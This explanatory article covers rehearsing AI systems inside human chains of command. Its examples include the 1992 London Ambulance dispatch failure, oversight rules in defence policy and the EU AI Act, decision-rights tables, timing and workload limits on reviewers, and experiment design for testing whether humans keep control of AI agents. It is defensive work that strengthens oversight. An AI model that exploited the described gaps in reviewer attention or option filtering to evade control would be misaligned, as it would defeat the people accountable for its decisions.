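# Operational exercises for integrating AI systems into human oversight and command structures

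## What it means for an AI system to fit a chain of command

An operational exercise for an AI system is a rehearsal in which the people who would work with the system do their real jobs with it, in a scenario the organisers have written, before the organisation relies on it. Armed forces, air traffic controllers, hospitals and nuclear plant operators hold such rehearsals or similar exercises. While a technical test can show that software gives good answers, a rehearsal tests whether an organisation using the software still decides, supervises and corrects mistakes in the way it intends to.

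### Command, control and oversight

Much of the vocabulary is military. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), the US Department of Defense uses "command and control" for a designated commander's exercise of authority and direction over forces to accomplish a mission. The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025), a doctrine manual, defines command as the authority and responsibility to lead an organisation towards a mission, and control as the authority to employ forces to achieve it. People speak of a radar aircraft "controlling" the fighters it directs, but Air Force doctrine calls this battle management, because directing aircraft is different from holding authority over them. AI software can likewise do a great deal of directing without any authority of its own, and problems arise when the people around it lose track of whose authority it is using.

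Commanders can delegate authority, but they keep the responsibility. Under Air Force doctrine, a subordinate who adapts a task in the field acts on the superior's authority, and the superior still answers for the mission. A commander can also approve "conditions-based authorities" in a plan ahead of time, often for a limited period. According to the doctrine, subordinates with too little authority may overstep it, and subordinates with too much may produce uncoordinated operations.

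An AI system fits a chain of command when the people who hold decision rights can still exercise them at the speed the system runs. Decision rights are an organisation's rules on who may decide, approve, veto or delegate which action. Human oversight is the ability of named people to understand, approve, correct or stop what a system does, in time to affect the outcome. Both terms apply to military and civilian organisations, including hospitals and control rooms, which have chains of command but rarely call them that.

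Organisations commonly arrange oversight in one of three ways. In the most cautious, which engineers call having a human in the loop, someone with the authority to decide must approve each action the system proposes before it happens. The protection this gives depends on how much attention the approver pays to each proposal. If one officer must approve sixty proposals an hour, they can spend an average of at most one minute on each.

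Alternatively, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it, an arrangement called a human on the loop. The supervisor then has to understand a problem and step in within the intervention window, the time between the first visible sign of an error and the point after which nobody can undo it. A window of twenty seconds is too short for a supervisor who needs forty seconds to understand the problem.

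People can also set limits in advance on the kinds of action, the area, the duration or the cost, and let the system act freely within them. Because people make these judgements before the system acts, the limits cannot account for anything they failed to foresee. The system must also recognise when it has reached a limit, even though its data may be faulty. Many deployments combine all three arrangements.

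### Model, agent and deployed system

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. An AI agent is a system that uses a model and tools to pursue a task over many steps, so it also includes instructions, memory and permissions. The deployed system also includes the operators, their training, screens and shift patterns, the fallback procedure, and the managers who set the targets.

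A model can score well while an agent built on it performs poorly. If a model gets 99 per cent of single steps right, an agent that needs a hundred such steps in a row, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, finishes without a mistake about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). An agent that checks its work may do much better, but the model's score is not enough to predict this. Predicting a deployed system's performance from the agent's is just as uncertain. Operators may catch the agent's errors, but they may also trust it too readily, feed it bad data, or miss an important alert because they have too many to clear.

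Organisations use several kinds of event to gather evidence at these levels, and their names get mixed up. The table shows how the events differ, using an ambulance control room as the example.

| Event | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component test | Engineers check one part alone against known right answers | Does the vehicle tracker report the correct street? |
| Demonstration | The developer shows that a function can work, usually in favourable conditions | The software picks an ambulance for ten prepared calls |
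| Training exercise | People practise their real roles against a set scenario in order to get better at them | Controllers rehearse a train crash |
| Experiment | The organisers deliberately vary something to find out its effect | Half the shifts keep paper records and half do not |
| Operational test | Ordinary users work the complete system under realistic conditions, against requirements fixed beforehand | A normal crew handles a full evening's load |
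| Shadow trial | The system works on live data, but nobody acts on its output | The software proposes ambulances while controllers choose by hand |

### The London Ambulance Service, October 1992

One well-documented case of a system that did not fit predates modern AI. On 26 October 1992 the London Ambulance Service let a computer-aided dispatch system choose ambulances for emergencies across the whole city, and by the next afternoon its staff had abandoned this method. The software followed programmed rules rather than learning from data, but it took over a judgement that people had previously made. The main account is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993).

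The service took 1,300 to 1,600 emergency calls a day, about one a minute. Under the old method, a control assistant wrote the details on a form, which a conveyor belt carried to a collection point. An allocator for one of London's three divisions then chose an ambulance, using notes about each vehicle from an "activation box". This method was slow. According to provisional figures in Hansard (1992), the record of Parliament, ambulances reached 64 per cent of emergency calls within 14 minutes in 1991–92, against a standard of 95 per cent.

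Managers wanted software to do nearly all of it. If the computer proposed a vehicle within 11 minutes of the incident, the person who took the call would accept the proposal and dispatch the vehicle. An allocator would have to use judgement only when no vehicle was that close.

For most of 1992 the service introduced the system piecemeal. It first tried vehicle tracking with data terminals in the ambulances in the North East division, where the crews seemed most supportive and were therefore a poor guide to how other crews would behave. Even so, the problems were plain. The software failed to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. Radio channels clogged at shift changes. When a crew took a different ambulance from the one assigned, the system issued an "exception message" that somebody had to clear by hand. But controllers still had paper and activation boxes, which they used to correct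 vehicle records and override bad proposals.

That changed at 07:00 on 26 October. The inquiry team found no relevant change to the software in the preceding weeks, but management changed the working arrangements all at once. Managers rearranged the control room, installed more terminals, and removed the paper and the activation boxes. They separated the allocators from the radio operators and from the staff who dealt with exception messages, merged three divisions into one London-wide operation, gave each type of call its own allocators, and let some call takers dispatch. From then on, staff used only the ambulances that the system proposed.

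A minister told Parliament that the system's component parts had been tested on dummy data, but South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry team found that nobody had tested them as an integrated whole. An attempt to do so in January 1992 was inconclusive because the software was unfinished. Nobody had tested the hardware under full load or tried switching to the second server. A memo of December 1991 postponed the review of radio capacity until after full implementation. The system needed near-perfect information about every vehicle, and piecemeal trials had shown that it would not get it, yet no test script included wrong locations or lost messages. Crews and controllers trained separately, and much of the training took place so early that skills had faded by the time the system went live. Of 1,513 problem reports, 81 were still open on launch morning, two of them in the category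 for severe degradation of service.

One warning came in March, when the service's systems manager wrote a review calling for volume testing of the communications. The Board had asked for the review but never received it. The chief executive told the regional authority that nothing further should go live before full testing, but he also wrote that there was "no evidence to suggest" the software would prove unreliable. The inquiry team did not accept that kind of assurance. It held that when lives depend on a system, someone has to produce positive evidence that the system works.

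The load on 26 October was light at first, and staff coped. Then calls increased, and wrong vehicle positions and statuses built up faster than allocators could spot them. The system sent several vehicles to one incident, or a distant vehicle when a nearer one was free. Each mistake left fewer ambulances recorded as available, so the next proposal was worse and took longer to compute, because the processing grew with distance. Unanswered exception messages generated more of them. The queue slowed everything down, and entries scrolled off the top of the screen before anyone had dealt with them. At one stage staff cleared the exception queue to gain speed, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance. People who had been waiting rang again, adding to the new calls.

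Mackinnon and Goodwin (1992) reported in *Ambulance chief quits after patients die in computer failure* that trouble was obvious to crews and controllers by the morning rush. They described callers held for up to 30 minutes and ambulances up to three hours late. The inquiry team found that the average ringing time peaked at around ten minutes on the first day. On the afternoon of 27 October, the control room went back to the half-manual method.

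That method also failed, shortly after 2am on 4 November, for a different reason. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that used up a little server memory with every dispatch and never released it. The system locked up when the memory ran out. The standby server did not take over because the supplier had designed the fallback for the paperless version and never set it up for the version with printers. Staff checked the voice tapes to account for every call, then returned to pen and paper. The disruption was small at that hour.

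So the ordinary software bug did little damage, and the serious breakdown happened while the computer was working largely as its designers had intended. Management blamed exceptional demand, and the Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, spoke of a "dramatic increase in calls" in her statement of 28 October (Hansard, 1992). But the service carried fewer emergency patients on each of the two days than on an average October day, and after allowing for repeat calls the volume was only 6 per cent above normal. The harm is harder to establish. A union official suggested up to 20 deaths. The inquiry team answered that coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the service for a death in any of them, but those findings are a weak guide to how many patients did worse because they had to wait.

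The inquiry team still wanted automation, and so did everyone it heard from. It asked for a system that fitted the service's structure and agreed procedures, had tested back-up, and was introduced over as long as four years. Computerised call taking would come first, with printed slips for the allocators. Next, the allocators would get reliable vehicle positions on a screen but still choose the ambulances themselves. Only later would the software propose ambulances, at first as suggestions to an allocator. Once there was "total confidence" in the proposals, call takers could dispatch on them, but only within a limit such as ten minutes from the incident. Allocators would thus first decide alone, then approve each proposal, and finally leave some dispatches to call takers working within preset limits. No trial can establish "total confidence", so a usable rule would specify an error rate instead.

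The service eventually built a more modest system that handled only call taking. McGrath's *The Golden Circle* describes how control room staff helped to shape it through prototypes before it went live in early 1996. The share of calls reached within 14 minutes rose from an average of 74 per cent in 1995 to 91 per cent in the last quarter of 1996. The service also had new money and was reorganising its staffing in that period, so the software can explain only part of the improvement.

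### Questions of fit

The London case raises five questions about any system that enters a chain of command, and the first is who decides. Formally, a call taker accepted each proposal, but the 11-minute rule meant that nobody had to judge whether the proposal was sensible. Crews and stations had long had a say in which vehicle went out. Managers expected the computer to end that practice, but crews could continue it, and each departure from the plan gave the control room another exception to clear.

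Who receives information matters just as much. On 26 October, controllers had instructions to minimise voice contact with crews. This let more dispatch messages through by data link, but wrong and duplicate allocations went uncorrected because crews could no longer easily tell controllers that another ambulance was already there.

Fitting a chain of command also depends on who can stop the system and what would replace it. At least 29 hours passed between the launch of the ambulance software and the return to the half-manual method. In *Software failure 'may be behind ambulance crisis'* (Watts and Mackinnon, 1992), safety consultant Robin Bloomfield said the only back-up seemed to be an expectation that people would make their own arrangements. He would have wanted several back-up systems and a detailed safety case. A safety case is a form of what this field now calls an assurance case, a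 structured argument that links evidence to the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

The time people have limits all of this. The national standard allowed three minutes from call to dispatch. An allocator had to notice a wrong choice within that time or soon after, while the screen scrolled and another emergency call arrived about every minute.

The last question is who answers for the result. The chief executive, who had set the budget and the deadline without discussing them with the Board, resigned on 28 October. The Board's chairman, Jim Harris, resigned when the inquiry reported. In a radio interview that Learning on Screen catalogues as *Jim Harris on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993), he accepted responsibility for the failure but argued that the Board had questioned management properly and received assurances that the system and the staff were ready. The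 inquiry team thought the lines of accountability had "looked secure on paper", but in practice the Board did not get the information it needed to do its job and did not appear to have looked for it.

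## Turning oversight rules into claims that can be tested

An exercise can hardly ever show that an organisation is breaking a rule such as "a human must approve", because almost any arrangement that includes a person satisfies it. The London Ambulance Service would have met this rule on the morning of 26 October 1992, when a person accepted every ambulance the computer proposed, but it still sent out wrong ambulances.

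An oversight rule becomes testable once it specifies who approves which action, what that person sees, how long they have, and what counts as approval. For an ambulance control room, the claim might be: "No ambulance leaves for an address more than ten minutes away until the duty allocator has seen the ambulance's last known position and how old that position is, and has accepted the proposal. At up to 20 proposals an hour, the allocator answers 95 per cent of them within 60 seconds." A single ambulance that leaves before these conditions are met refutes the first sentence. Evaluators can use the control room's logs to determine whether the second is true, at least under the conditions of the exercise.

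An allocator who approved everything without reading it would still pass, so the claim also needs a standard for the quality of approvals, such as the share of seeded faults (errors the organisers plant on purpose) that the allocator must reject.

### The rules as of December 2026

The US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. It issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the current one in January 2023. The directive requires weapon systems to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that in 2016 US diplomats at the United Nations called the vagueness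 deliberate because the right level depends on the setting. That may be sensible policy, but testers cannot check whether a system meets the requirement until someone defines the appropriate level for a particular weapon and mission.

Officials sometimes describe the requirement as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the 2012 version did not require a human in the loop or even use the phrase, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS. The current standard does not require constant operator control either. In a test, one engagement without an operator's approval would break an in-the-loop rule but might be acceptable under the "appropriate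 levels" standard.

Other parts of the policy are easier to test. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote that the directive's procedures ensure, among other things, that weapons function as intended, stay within a geographical area and allow for termination. Testers can draw a boundary and see whether the weapon crosses it, or order it to stop and time the response. Just Security describes a harder case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. Organisers could add this to an exercise as an inject, an event that forces a response, and see whether the operators and their commander agree on who has to approve the next step.

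The directive may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive was publicly known by early December, so testers still have to work from the 2023 version.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers much more than weapons, including decision-support software, which proposes options and leaves the decision to a person. Version 1.1, dated November 2024, still appears to be the current one, although the ministry promised a review at least every two years.

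In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" a recommended one. For every agreed context of use, teams must set out where people are involved and who is accountable, and they must review this when the context changes. They must analyse how they divide functions between people and AI to prevent gaps in accountability. If they demonstrate performance anywhere other than on the final operational system, they must analyse and mitigate the differences. This requirement applies to nearly every exercise. Teams must also take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, and an exercise can show whether anyone on shift has the authority and means to do that.

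However, the ministry only recommends that each requirement include an explanation of how the team will show it has been met. The cover note also describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. It lets teams that cannot yet comply plan how they will.

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still matters for civilian organisations in this field because its list of high-risk uses includes the dispatch of emergency services. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers (the companies that develop the systems) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to myctrl.tools' compliance guide *Art. 14 Human Oversight*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output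 correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and disregard the output or stop the system. Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, law enforcement and emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

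An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether a tired operator would press it requires observing operators. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) makes the general point that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover oversight requirements. Awareness of automation bias is an especially difficult case. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how hard it is to enforce a provider's duty to enable this awareness in another organization's staff. Operators can also know about the bias and still give in to it, so testing their behavior is more useful than giving them a questionnaire about the bias.

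One of the Act's oversight rules is already close to a testable claim. When a system identifies a person remotely, for example by their face, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The text Mishcon de Reya reproduces has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers the requirement disproportionate. Testers can count the confirmations, but they must first define "separately", because a second checker who sees the first one's answer may simply repeat it.

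The Act also regulates some of the testing. Under *Article 60*, providers may test Annex III systems in real-world conditions if they have a testing plan. The plan must describe the test's objectives, methods, monitoring and conduct, and its scope in place, time and population. Member states may allow similar tests of AI in products such as vehicles and aircraft under the new *Article 60a*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which has applied since 2 August 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The Act's definition of real-world testing excludes laboratories and simulated environments, so a rehearsal in a simulator needs no such plan, but a trial on real emergency calls probably would.

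### Claim, evidence and argument

A testable claim is one of three parts of an assurance case. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the other two as the evidence, which is what people have observed of the system, and the argument for why observations made under test conditions support a claim about the system in use.

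It is easy to forget the argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. The London Ambulance Service had months of evidence from its piecemeal trials, but all of it came from controllers who still had their paper and activation boxes. An honest attempt to write down why the trials supported a paperless launch would have shown that none of them had tested working without paper.

An argument that an exercise result will hold in real operations has to cover at least the software version, the crew, the workload and the information on the screens. If the exercise used experienced volunteers on a quiet afternoon, somebody needs to explain why the result should hold for an ordinary crew at night. If nobody can explain this well, the organisation can narrow the claim to what it tested ("with two allocators, at up to 20 proposals an hour") or run another exercise.

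AI agents make the argument harder to sustain. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. An agent may choose its own sources and tools, hand work to other agents outside the test, and keep memories that change its later behaviour. Evidence about it can therefore go out of date without any declared update. The review found no support for broad claims about how such systems behave as a whole, though narrower claims may be possible as methods mature.

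One group of assumptions concerns whether people can supervise the system at all. Richard and colleagues argue that these assumptions are harder to rely on with agents, but they did not assess how to test them, because that requires studies with human participants, which were outside the practices they reviewed. Exercises can supply some of this evidence. The people who run them should not decide alone whether the results are good enough, because the decision to field a system also depends on operational need, cost and schedule, and usually belongs to someone outside the test organisation.

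### The decision-rights table

An organisation cannot test whether the right person approved an action until it has decided who that person is. A decision-rights table sets this out row by row. The invented example below is for an ambulance control room in which software proposes the dispatches.

| Action | Approver | Information shown | Time allowed | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an ambulance that is within ten minutes of the patient | Call taker | Address, vehicle position and its age | 30 seconds | Allocator |
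| Send an ambulance from further away | Allocator | The same, plus the two next-nearest vehicles | 60 seconds | Shift manager |
| Divert an ambulance already on its way to a patient | Allocator | Both patients' conditions and expected waits | 60 seconds | Shift manager |
| Stop using the software's proposals | Shift manager | Length of the queue, number of wrong positions found | 5 minutes | Duty director |

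Each cell gives the organisers something to check. They can call the allocator away and see whether a diversion reaches the shift manager, or stop updating a vehicle's position and see whether anyone notices that it is out of date. Before the exercise, they can also ask call takers, allocators and managers to fill in the table separately, since differing answers would show that staff disagree about who is in charge.

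The table also needs a rule for what happens when the time runs out. Holding the ambulance back may delay a patient's care by several minutes, while sending it automatically means a busy allocator approves dispatches by doing nothing. Either rule can be defensible, but the organisation should choose one deliberately.

Some software steps do not look like decisions and are easy to leave out of a testable claim. If the software closes an alert, ranks the options or drops one from the list, it has limited what the approver can choose, and the approver may never find out.

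### Time and workload

For each row, the people involved have to be quick enough to correct a mistake. The condition is:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ intervention window

Suppose the software sends a crew to the wrong one of two streets with the same name. Once the wrong street appears on the map, controllers have 180 seconds to redirect the crew before it is too far away to reach the patient in time. In rehearsals, controllers take an average of 70 seconds to notice the error, 50 to work out what has happened, 20 to decide what to do and 30 to reach the crew by radio. The average total is 170 seconds, which is within the limit.

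The claim should state how often controllers must succeed, for example in 95 per cent of cases, because an average can hide frequent failures. If the totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, about 37 per cent of attempts take longer than 180 seconds. Organisers should also time the four steps separately, because an alarm helps people who notice too late but does not relieve a crowded radio channel. AI agents may shorten the window. Richard and colleagues point out that when agents delegate to one another, less time passes between a failure and its consequences.

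The second condition is about workload:

proposals per hour × review time per proposal < reviewer's available time per hour

Suppose software makes 40 proposals an hour and a careful review takes two minutes. One reviewer doing nothing else can carefully review only 30 an hour, however skilled or motivated they are, so 80 proposals would be left unreviewed by the end of an eight-hour shift. If the log shows that one person approved all 40 within the hour, the reviews averaged at most 90 seconds each, and the claim that every proposal gets two minutes is false.

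Most reviewers also answer the phone, brief colleagues and take breaks. With 45 minutes of each hour left for reviewing, the limit drops to 22 proposals. An organisation over its limit can add reviewers, reduce the number of proposals or require approval only for the riskier ones. It can also ask for faster reviews, but it then has to show that reviewers working at that speed still catch the seeded faults.

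Reviews can be delayed even when the workload is just under the limit, because proposals arrive unevenly. Suppose a reviewer has the full hour available and receives 27 proposals, which take 54 minutes to review. If the proposals arrive at random and each review takes exactly two minutes, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of nine minutes before a review starts. At 15 proposals an hour, the average wait is one minute. If the system acts while a proposal waits for review, this delay uses up the intervention window, so an exercise should test reviewer workload and the intervention window together, at the heaviest load the organisation expects.

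### Agent Network

In June 2026 the US military announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, makes several commitments about human control. It is unclear whether Directive 3000.09 applies, because the directive's definitions concern weapon systems and, as Just Security notes, do not clearly cover agents that propose courses of action to a commander. Oversight may therefore depend more on the commitments in the announcement.

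Only one of these commitments, that Agent Network does not autonomously strike targets, is specific enough to test as it stands. Testers can connect the agents to simulated weapons and search the logs for a strike order that no authorised person gave. One such order would refute the claim. Finding none supports the claim only for the situations in the exercise, so engineers should also show that the agents lack the permissions to issue such an order.

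The same sentence in the announcement also rules out autonomous *selection* of targets, which is harder to test. If agents sift through a thousand objects and show a commander three, the commander makes the final choice, but the agents have already excluded the other 997. The department has not defined selection, so it is unclear whether this counts. A testable version of the rule might require that commanders can see which objects the agents rejected and why, and that they recover a stated share of the real targets that organisers have deliberately caused the agents to miss.

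The department also promises that commanders "remain in charge of every decision", and its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, speaks of "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Neither statement can be tested, because neither specifies which commander, which decisions, what information or how much time. The workload condition suggests starting with the rates at which agents produce options and commanders review them, which the announcement does not give. If the agents produce a new option every 90 seconds and a commander needs two minutes to review each one, the commander cannot keep up, like the reviewer above.

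The promises about speed are measurable but incomplete. "Within seconds" needs a number and a starting point, and a "significant" cut in the time from spotting a development to acting on it needs a baseline, such as the same staff working without the agents. Meeting these promises could also make oversight worse, because somebody might have used the time saved to check the option.

Finally, the department commits to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. An auditor could confirm that tests took place, but could confirm that they were rigorous only if the department had set the pass marks beforehand. It may have done so without publishing them.

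Even with pass marks, somebody would have to list every agent and every action it can take before filling in a decision-rights table. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence security official outside the programme said that offices across the department are starting to deploy agents and let staff build their own. The official called keeping track of each agent's performance a major challenge, and the article adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

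## Tabletops, simulations, field exercises and what each can show

An organisation can test a claim about human oversight in a tabletop exercise, in a simulator or in the field, and the claim may hold in one setting and fail in another. In an invented example, a duty officer at a military headquarters has six transport helicopters and more requests than they can meet. At present a staff planner proposes who gets a helicopter, and the officer approves or changes the proposal. The headquarters wants an AI tool to make the proposals instead, and needs to know whether the officer would keep real control over the allocation.

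Evaluators could plant bad proposals, such as a flight to a landing site that closed an hour ago, and count how many the officer rejects before take-off. They could then compare how often the officer rejects bad proposals from the tool with how often the officer rejects equally bad ones from the planner.

They should also decide in advance what each result would mean. McCue's *The Practice of Military Experimentation* (2003) draws on his four years at the US Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory. It defines an experiment as an event that can turn out in more than one way, a question with more than one answer, and a matching between the two, which experimenters nearly always fix beforehand. The headquarters might decide to go ahead with the tool if officers reject at least 90 per cent of the bad proposals, and to redesign the screen if they reject fewer. If people work out what the result means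 only afterwards, McCue calls it an exploration.

### Four requirements for a valid experiment

Richard Kass, a psychologist who spent 25 years on US military tests and experiments, set out a widely applicable checklist in *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (2008). Under this checklist, people must be able to use the new capability, experimenters must be able to detect a change and isolate its cause, and the result must apply to real operations. Kass gives the example of a two-day exercise in which a unit looks for targets with its current sensors on the first day and with new sensors on the second.

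If the new sensors break down or their operators have had too little training, a low score does not show how useful the sensors could be. Kass calls it "almost a truism" that the main lesson of most experiments is that the new capability was not ready. The scenario must also give people a reason to use the capability. For example, a duty officer who receives only good proposals from a tool has no chance to show control over it.

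Detecting a change is hard when there are few observations and results also vary for other reasons, such as the weather or the skill of the crew. Suppose officers reject, on average, 90 per cent of the planner's bad proposals but only 80 per cent of the tool's. With ten bad proposals from each, the most likely result is nine rejections against eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the usual statistical standards, evaluators would need about 200 bad proposals from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more if the same few officers judged them all. If officers rejected only 50 per cent of the tool's bad proposals, about 20 from each would be enough.

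Evaluators can attribute even a clear change to the wrong cause. In the sensor exercise, operators may find more targets on the second day because they practised on the first. Kass's 2009 briefing *Framework For Understanding Experiment Design Validity* shows how much the order of trials matters. Suppose an old and a new system are equally good, and a crew scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 from Monday to Thursday as it learns. If it uses the old system on the first two days and the new one on the last two, the totals are 3 and 7, making the new system look more than twice as good. Alternating the systems daily gives 4 and 6. Using the old system on Monday and Thursday and the new one on Tuesday and Wednesday gives 5 and 5, correctly showing no difference. This order cancels the effect of learning completely only if the crew improves at a steady rate.

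Evaluators can avoid the problem by giving each system to a different crew, but then one crew may be better or more motivated than another. Kass recommends assigning people at random or matching the groups, and rotating the data collectors between the groups.

Finally, a result has to hold outside the experiment. Kass warns against the "golden crew", which has had far more training than ordinary users will get. McCue repeats an extreme case from the strategist Herman Kahn. German tests of an anti-aircraft gun suggested that one round in four would hit, but the wartime average was one in 5,000. Kahn attributed much of the gap to the test crews, whom he described as "athletes with Ph.D.s in physics".

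### Why no single event meets all four

Kass argues that a completely valid experiment is impossible because satisfying one requirement works against the others. Experimenters hold conditions steady and repeat trials so they can detect and explain changes, but this makes the experiment less like real operations, where conditions vary and events do not repeat.

The helicopter example shows how severe this conflict can be. Suppose the tool makes 20 proposals an hour and, in normal use, one in 100 is bad. Evaluators would have to watch for 1,000 hours to collect 200 bad proposals. If they make one proposal in five bad, they need only 50 hours, but the officer then sees an error every 15 minutes on average and will probably check more carefully than on an ordinary shift, so the evaluators would be measuring precisely how officers behave when they expect errors, rather than how they behave in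 normal use.

Which requirement to prioritise depends on the size of the effect and the decision to be made. Kass suggests favouring control when experimenters expect a small effect and need to measure it precisely, and realism when they expect a large one and want to know whether it appears with typical units. This advice is only partly useful for oversight. A realistic exercise with a few seeded faults could reveal that an officer has stopped reading the proposals altogether, which is a large effect, but it would probably miss a slow decline in the officer's attention, which is a small one.

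### Four kinds of experiment

Kass compares four methods. The table adds the discussion-based tabletop, which he does not rate.

| Form | What goes in | Who takes part | What comes out | Good for | Weak at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic wargame | A scenario and each side's plans | Staff officers on two sides, and a neutral team | How a campaign unfolds with each capability | Detecting large changes | Isolating the cause |
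| Simulation without people | A computer model and its settings | Nobody, once it starts | Results of many identical or slightly varied runs | Detecting a change and isolating its cause | Applying the result to real operations |
| Simulation with people | Simulated live data and usable software | Real operators or staff | Logged and timed decisions | A compromise between control and realism | Detecting small changes |
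| Field experiment | A working prototype and real equipment | Real units | Observations from one or a few trials | Applying the result to real operations | Getting the capability to work; detecting and explaining a change |
| Discussion-based tabletop | A scenario and questions | People who know the work or set its rules | Disagreements, gaps and questions to test | Choosing what to test | All four requirements |

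In an analytic wargame, the Blue players give their course of action (their plan for reaching an objective) to a white cell, the neutral team that runs the game. The Red players then plan a counter-move, and the white cell rules on the outcome. Organisers might play the same campaign twice, once with the planner allocating helicopters and once with the tool. If the commander's plans differ greatly between the two games, the tool may be influencing more than transport, but organisers can't be sure because the opponents will also have made different choices the second time. The game also proceeds move by move, so the duty officer may have far longer to study a proposal than on a real shift.

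Playing a wargame many more times would help, but large games cost too much to repeat that often. CNA, a research organisation that advised the US Naval War College on experiments of this kind, concluded that one run of a large operational wargame is expensive and poorly suited to scientific experiments.

A simulation without people is easy to repeat. Designers choose the starting conditions, and the computer runs the battle to the end. They can then change one thing, such as the range of a sensor, and run it again. For the helicopter question, however, they would have to program an artificial duty officer. If they specified that this officer spends two minutes on each proposal and catches 85 per cent of the bad ones, 10,000 simulated shifts would show how the queue grows as requests increase and how many bad flights would leave. The shifts would not show whether a real officer catches 85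 per cent, because the designers chose that number.

A simulation with people fits the question best. A real duty officer sits at the real screen, receives simulated requests as they would arrive on a shift, and has to answer before the helicopters leave. Evaluators can plant the same errors for every officer and time each response. The drawbacks, according to Kass, are that human decisions vary, which makes changes harder to detect, and that people often play differently against a computer than against a human opponent. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a planned US military contest in which Marines and other service members will face an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Such a tournament can show how people fight against an AI system, but not how well they supervise one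 on their own side.

In a field experiment, the officer works at an actual headquarters with real crews, radios and interruptions. Evaluators might discover there that the officer leaves the tool logged in for a clerk to use, or calls a pilot before approving anything. A simulator could easily leave out both the clerk and the pilot. But the prototype has to work, everyone has to know how to use it, and there is seldom time for more than a few trials. *Conducting Warfighting Experiments at the National Training Center* (Grossman, 1995) similarly concludes that a single experimental rotation at the US Army's main desert training ground can provide important qualitative insights, but that the numbers it produces are of limited use. If the officer accepts two of three bad proposals in the field, the headquarters has good reason to investigate, but it can't reliably estimate the error rate from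 so few cases.

A shadow trial offers real data without the danger, but the officer then has nothing at stake in approving a bad proposal.

### The discussion-based tabletop

In a tabletop, people sit in a room and talk through what they would do as a scenario develops. The military uses the term "wargame" loosely, and McCue notes that what Marines call a wargame is often "really just a systematic discussion of alternatives".

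A tabletop can still follow a strict method. The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) describes a four-step method for finding out how cyberattacks could stop a US system from carrying out its mission. The steps are preparation, the exercise itself, analysis and reporting. Preparation typically takes 30 to 60 days, because the organisers must choose a mission, collect the system's technical documents, and agree how to rate the likelihood and impact of each attack.

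Participants work in three teams. The operational team, which includes the system's users, defenders, maintainers and engineers, plans a realistic mission. An opposing team, ideally of four to eight people with experience of cyberattacks or cyber testing, looks for ways to make the mission fail. A control team organises the event and keeps the discussion on track.

The Department of War lets notetakers halt the discussion to clear up a vague statement. They also record who said what, and organisers can make this easier by giving every participant a number to call out before speaking. The department recommends at least four notetakers when there are more than 25 participants.

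The department regards the analysis after the exercise as the critical step. In three working meetings, a smaller group assesses each attack's likelihood and effect on the mission and places it on a five-by-five risk matrix. It also recommends ways to reduce the risks. The resulting list covers a representative set of plausible attacks rather than every possible one. Testers are then supposed to check the findings on the system itself.

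The headquarters could adapt this method to its helicopter tool. Duty officers, pilots and the tool's engineers would walk through a night's requests while an opposing team suggested failures, such as a forged request or a weather feed that stops updating without warning. For each failure, the group would ask who could notice it, on which screen, and what that person would be allowed to do. A later simulation would include the most serious failures as seeded faults.

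### The US Army's AI tabletop of April 2026

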